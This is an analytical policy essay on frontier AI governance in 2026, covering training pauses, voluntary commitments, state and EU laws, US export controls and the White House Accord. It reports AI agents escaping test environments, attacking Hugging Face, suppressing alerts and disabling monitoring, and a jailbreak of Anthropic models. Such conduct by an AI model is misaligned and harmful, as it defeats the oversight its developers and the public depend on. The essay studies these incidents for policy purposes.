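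In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months and said it would resume only after adding safety measures. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked it to an internal research model that escaped a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in its network filters. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers worried about unauthorized behavior.

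Rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after halting GPT-6.1, and the new model roughly tied for first place on Epoch's index. OpenAI might have held a lead without the interruptions, but it stayed at the frontier. That counts against the claim that a developer cannot stop for even a few weeks without falling far behind.

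Anthropic's delay in November was different because, by the company's account, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Amodei postponed the start of the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial and estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

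At Epoch's rate of progress, six weeks adds about 1.6 index points, roughly half of Google's distance from the top in October. Anthropic was also better placed than most developers to absorb the delay, because it had just released one of the two best models available. Any harm will appear in 2027, when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have, though the company may recover some of the time during training. Rivals' releases in November therefore cannot show whether the delay hurt Anthropic.

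The motives are harder to establish than the dates, because the main evidence for them is each company's own explanation, and each company has reason to choose a flattering one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some people read Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It announced the delay afterward, so the marketing explanation fits the September essay better than the delay, though a reputation for caution is still valuable to a listed company. OpenAI's pauses also had several possible causes, including fear of another accident, legal exposure and real concern for the public.

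The public record probably also overstates how careful the companies are, because they usually announce when they delay a model for safety but not when they drop a test. One report's summary describes investigations by OpenAI and Anthropic into tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of these incidents led to a delay or should have.

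### A safeguard with a measured effect

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it took the unusual step of publishing how much its safeguard reduced the model's hacking ability. Removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the safeguard removed less than a fifth of the improvement between the two models.

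The change was meant to lower the hacking score, so the 9.5 points reflect its benefit as well as any commercial loss. That loss would come from worse performance in ordinary programming or security work, which the hacking score does not isolate. It was evidently not crippling, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison. Removing material from training also suits open-weight models better than filtering requests, because a user who downloads the weights can run them without the filter, though a skilled user could still train the missing knowledge back in.

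Moonshot took this step without a clear lead over the closed models and without a promise from its rivals to do the same. This supports the view that competing developers can adopt safeguards that take little effort, but because the score was still 81% afterward, it is weak evidence that they can adopt sufficient ones.

### Scores against promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

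A zero here means that the company published nothing that earned credit. It may have protected its weights well but kept the details secret, which there are good security reasons to do. But rivals cannot rely on a promise they cannot check, so the low average is a failure of the commitments even if the companies' actual security was better than their scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, assesses developers more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds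 human ability. The grades depend on the experts' judgment of what is adequate, so the order of the companies is more informative than the letters. The three companies closest to the frontier ranked highest, whereas one would expect them to rank lowest if carelessness were the main way to get ahead. But they also have the most money to spend on safety and face the most scrutiny.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state numerically how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since. But the researchers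 also calculated that a company adopting all the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks would score 52%, which is 17 points higher than the best company scored.

### The race to the top

That shortfall bears on the main argument that competition might improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible, which puts pressure on others to match them. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

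Recent commitments to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, fit this account. Anthropic promised them in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. Safety frameworks spread similarly after 2023, but so did exceptions that apply when rivals are careless. Companies have been slower to copy each other's more demanding practices.

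The pauses are weaker evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI interrupted training in August and September, before Anthropic postponed its next model, so Anthropic's delay cannot have prompted those pauses. Imitation may have played some part in November, but both companies had also just learned that their models could break into other organizations' systems. That discovery would have led them to similar decisions even if neither cared what the other did.

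Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that by building leading models, Anthropic encourages others to race on capability as well as on safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices in the industry are inadequate. He also notes that companies have not given evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy also works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. He still thinks Anthropic's record is good enough to justify the strategy overall.

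That judgment requires comparing the industry with one in which Anthropic did not exist or stayed behind the frontier, which nobody can observe. The opposite claim, that competition has made developers careless, has the same problem because every frontier developer has rivals. The record supports the narrower conclusion that companies copy safety practices quickly when they are visible and fairly cheap, and interrupt training mainly after something has gone wrong. A strict requirement would therefore add most where a precaution is expensive, hard for outsiders to see, or needed before the first accident.

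With better records, researchers could at least test whether competitive pressure shortens safety work. If developers reported when they began and finished testing each model, and which planned tests they dropped, researchers could check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a rival's release.

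## Laws already in force: what they demand and what compliance has shown

By December 2026, two sets of binding rules applied specifically to frontier developers. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follows in two stages.

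AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions and much of their wording. The European rules cover more models and carry much larger fines than the three state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
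|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵; the Commission can add smaller ones |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Every provider of a covered model |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (registration); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
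| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Outside checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
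| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training. The state laws count the steps used in later fine-tuning as well as those in the original run.

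### Making a company's own rules binding

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model may pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The statute does not set the capability thresholds or specify how well the safeguards must work.

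The company must also publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. New York and Illinois copied this structure, although in New York the company needs the regulator's agreement to change the schedule.

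A law that holds companies to their own frameworks suits an enforcer with little technical expertise. A state lawyer would struggle to judge whether a filter could stop a skilled biologist from getting help with a weapon. But if a company's framework promised outside experts four weeks to attack its filters before each release, and they got only four days, the lawyer could prove the breach with contracts and emails. Companies can also improve their methods without waiting for the legislature to amend a technical standard.

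SB 53 lets a developer decide how strict its own legal commitments will be. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve it, and nothing in SB 53 prevents the new version from being weaker. A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

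The penalty clause makes a developer liable for failing to follow its framework but not for writing a vague one. A developer that promises four weeks of testing therefore takes on a legal risk that it could mostly avoid by promising "appropriate" testing. The 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 already had too few measurable limits before any such penalty applied. New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it. New York's wording might help if the new office is prepared to reject a document that lacks detail.

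All three laws exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that the public can already find in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". This rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument, in which a developer claims that its model's help with a weapon doesn't count because a rival's model gives the same help. But the laws leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, so a company can still write a framework that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival has none, as OpenAI did in its 2025 policy.

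### Small fines and unpunished duties

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as large, takes in $1 million in less than a day. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation. If skipping a week of tests brought such a company an extra $20 million, a $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

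The total penalty may be greater, because one episode can involve several violations. A company might skip a promised test, publish a misleading account of it and then fail to report what went wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws do not clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at one amount per day. No court has settled how to count violations. A company found to have broken its own safety rules could also lose customers, which may matter more than the fine.

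Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report, disclose critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But under the main penalty clauses in all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking those duties. Revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous an investor-funded laboratory is, because such a company could train one of the most capable models in the world before it had sold anything. It would not need a framework until the year after its revenue passed the limit, unless a parent company's revenue already put it over.

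### What lawmakers removed

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts, and CSIS found it in none of the newer state bills.

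Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored where a model would be used. He then convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency and led to SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Part of Newsom's objection still applies to SB 53, since it also covers only the largest models.

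New York also weakened its bill after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amended act omits audits and whistleblower protections, among other provisions, and lowers the fines.

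California's SB 53 was amended in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text dropped the requirement, CSIS reports. New York's bill also lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

The ban on "unreasonable" risk, which Hochul's rewrite removed, would have been hard to apply. Courts would have had to decide how much danger is acceptable when the developer's own experts cannot measure it well, and a company could not have known in advance whether it was complying. But the ban was the only duty in either bill that limited how dangerous a released model could be. A developer can now release a dangerous model without violating the state AI statutes if it has followed a weak framework and described the danger honestly.

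### What New York and Illinois added

New York gave its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, two powers that California did not. The office can adopt rules, including extra reporting and publication requirements, and it can charge large developers proportionate shares of its running costs, so it need not rely on a yearly appropriation to pay specialists. Illinois also collects fees from the companies it supervises. Since only a handful of companies qualify, each would pay a substantial share, and a regulator funded this way has to guard against the companies coming to think it answers to them.

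In both states, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement works more like a register of companies than a license. The statement must give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus anything else the regulator requires on its form, and neither law lists a dangerous model as a reason to refuse a filing. A company that operates without a current statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes.

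Illinois's main addition is a mandatory audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, signed on July 6, as the first in any state to require one. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to assess whether it has substantially complied. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, examines internal controls and explains any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

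A compliance audit checks only whether a company did what it promised. If the company promised little and did it, the auditor should report that it complied. The auditor does not have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate for the danger, which a safety case would address.

The rules on independence are also incomplete. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. A careless auditor doesn't have to return its fee if an accident later exposes what it missed. In the model by Bova and colleagues, private inspection worked because careless auditors had to return their fees. Illinois has no licensing system for auditors either.

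Auditors may be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The law firm advises companies to use the time before 2028 to find candidates. If audits had been required from 2026, companies would probably have had to hire whoever was available.

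### The European duties

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider can try to show that a model above it doesn't carry systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test. It also covers a wider range of harms than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

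Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Under these rules, unlike the American ones, a company that has followed its own document may still be in breach if the Commission concludes that it did too little to reduce the risk.

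The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties in practice. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, while other companies have to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

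Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework much like the American ones and sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. It also sets criteria in advance for how much systemic risk it will accept. If a model doesn't meet them, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. This is close to an if-then commitment backed by a regulator. The company drafts its own criteria, as in California, but the AI Office sees them and can object. The chapter also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

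The Commission can demand information and evaluate models, and it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three American statutes gives its regulator an equivalent of that last power over a dangerous model. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not necessarily stop a company from using it internally in California, where an escape might begin.

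### Stages and later changes

The European duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine providers began on August 2, 2026, four months before December 2026. In the year before that power began, companies and the AI Office could work out what a good report looks like without companies risking a fine for each mistake, but a company could also ignore a request with little immediate consequence.

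A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not move the August 2026 date for fines on model providers.

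California's SB 53 took effect only three months after the governor signed it, which was feasible because the largest developers already had frameworks. The legislature varied the duties by developer size rather than phasing them in over time. A few apply to every frontier developer, and most apply only to large ones. New York originally planned to start its law 90 days after enactment but moved the date to 2027, which also gives its new office time to hire.

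No state increases a developer's legal duties when a model crosses a particular capability threshold. Each company is supposed to set requirements that increase with capability in its own framework. The statutory categories depend on computing power and revenue, which are easy to establish, but the definitions go out of date. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year whether to change them. It has to favor definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, which will tend to keep computing power in the definitions. The department can only advise, so any change needs a new law. The European Commission can amend its own threshold without new legislation.

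Congress could override some of these laws. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a House draft that would override state laws on model development for three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports work on a bill that would override only weaker state laws.

### A narrow definition of an incident

How much a reporting deadline achieves depends on what a company has to report. The state laws recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

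- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

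Under this definition, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. The European Code is stricter, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the same gap. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, but no injuries were reported and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke, and whether the episode revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether the category applies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes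 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This later discovery looks like a better fit for the fourth category.

If lawmakers want warnings before a disaster, they have to count near misses as reportable incidents. A broader definition would include many trivial events, and the California office that receives the reports is an emergency agency rather than a technical one. But a clause covering unauthorized access to any outside system would be easy to apply, and it would have covered the July attack without a debate about whether the attack was catastrophic.

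The public can see little of this reporting. California exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from its public records law. The state's first annual report, with anonymized and combined figures, is due from January 1, 2027. New York's equivalent begins in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until then, outsiders have no official count to use in judging whether companies are reporting what they should.

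### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI denied the allegation. The group could make it because companies now have to publish documents that outsiders can compare with their conduct. However, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

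The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger case. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

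The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which lets officials act against a condition that endangers or obstructs the community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the same two grounds. Both laws are older and more general than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

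The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing safeguards it applies to its public products. It also alleges that the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

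Several of these allegations would fit SB 53. The state says that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and the statute penalizes both where they concern a company's safety framework or its management of catastrophic risk. The remedies Bonta seeks suggest why he used older laws. SB 53 provides a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, but he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up profits from the practices he objects to. With a nuisance claim, the state also doesn't have to fit the attack into one of the four categories of critical incident.

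OpenAI answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has been open about the incidents, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The state, however, alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

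In the dispute over documents, California had a frontier AI law, a subpoena and jurisdiction over a San Francisco company, yet the state says it could not get a full list of incidents in the weeks before it sued. SB 53 gives officials no routine right to inspect a developer. An embedded evaluator or a standing duty to keep and hand over incident logs would have given the state a better starting point than a request made after the damage.

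California was at least willing to sue OpenAI, even though the state budget's dependence on the AI industry could easily have made officials cautious. The industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

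The case also moved slowly by the industry's standards. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after he filed. A judgment may take years, and by then the company could have replaced the models, the test environment and most of the safeguards that the complaint describes.

OpenAI's objection to being singled out may be weak as a legal defense, but it matters for the race between developers. A court order would bind only OpenAI, leaving Anthropic, Google and Meta free to run similar tests with whatever precautions they chose. If compliance were expensive, California would have imposed on one developer the kind of restraint that companies say they cannot adopt alone. A ruling that unsafe testing is a public nuisance would reach further, because the state could then threaten any developer operating in California with the same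 claim.

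## Government action without a statute: the United States in 2026

The federal government had fewer legal tools than California because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. When models with strong hacking abilities arrived in 2026, officials invited developers to submit them for review, used export law against one company, made a request to another, and later got a voluntary pledge from six.

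### An invitation to submit models

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

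The test covers only hacking ability. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon, or being hard to control, would not qualify a model. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21 but called it off, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* in the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026). The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

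### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most capable models. The company now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use them inside or outside the United States. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

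Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised it with the Treasury secretary, and Amodei had refused senior officials' request to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

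This is partly a marginal-risk argument, which has some force when applied to misuse, but outsiders cannot check it against the government's evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis.

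White House officials initially wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The final terms were much looser. On June 26, Commerce allowed about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew all the controls, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff. By then, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak at issue and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

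The controls mainly stopped Anthropic from selling the models, not from training new ones, so they probably hurt its revenue and customers' trust more than they slowed its research. The loss of the models also reduced the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that the company needs a license. The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

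Both grounds are open to challenge. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers to prompts, but never the weights or the code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

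Commerce's best argument is probably that access to a model makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Export rules already let companies give compiled programs to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from those programs.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether it had tested every developer's models against the same standard. Kessler later said the kind of letter Commerce had sent did not require an interagency review.

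Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which ended the harm Legion wanted the court to stop. The court may therefore never decide whether Commerce had the authority, and Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter.

### The request to OpenAI and the unpublished framework

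While most of Anthropic's customers were still cut off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, gave officials the names of customers and received feedback from them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). During the limited release, the company planned to have people spend two more weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It called the arrangement voluntary and said such a process should not become the long-term default. The German broadcaster DW reported that a general release followed.

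A request needs no legal basis, but OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused one. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, called this "a backdoor licensing regime". Voluntary review backed by that threat works much like a license, except that it has no published criteria and no appeal.

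The framework promised in the June order was ready in early August, but the administration kept it private. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that reports suggest it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. That would make the framework one of the few American measures to restrict internal use before release, although only for models that a company chooses to submit.

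The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Their developers may therefore face fewer obstacles, or may lose customers who prefer a government-approved model. In September, 28 organizations from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench them. Secrecy also weakens the framework as a safety measure, because developers cannot design precautions to meet a standard they have not seen.

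### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, relied on the companies instead. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarized reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed and drafted the accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

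The Accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
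4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer starts during training, so it could catch a dangerous model well before release. The third is the most promising but the least defined. According to the National Law Review, the Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test a model or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The Accord also does not specify what the board must do about a serious finding. No agency supervises the arrangement, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Illinois's audit law at least sets some rules on independence and publication.

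Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the dates listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

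| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

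The auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and each company may end up writing its own standards. The audits themselves have no set date. The commitment to a board meeting is even weaker, since under the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) the companies only "will aim to" hold one. Some signatories have gone further by accepting embedded evaluators.

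### The task force and the idea of an industry watchdog

On October 4, Trump set up the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI and has commissioned a report on cyber risks, biosecurity and the control of models.

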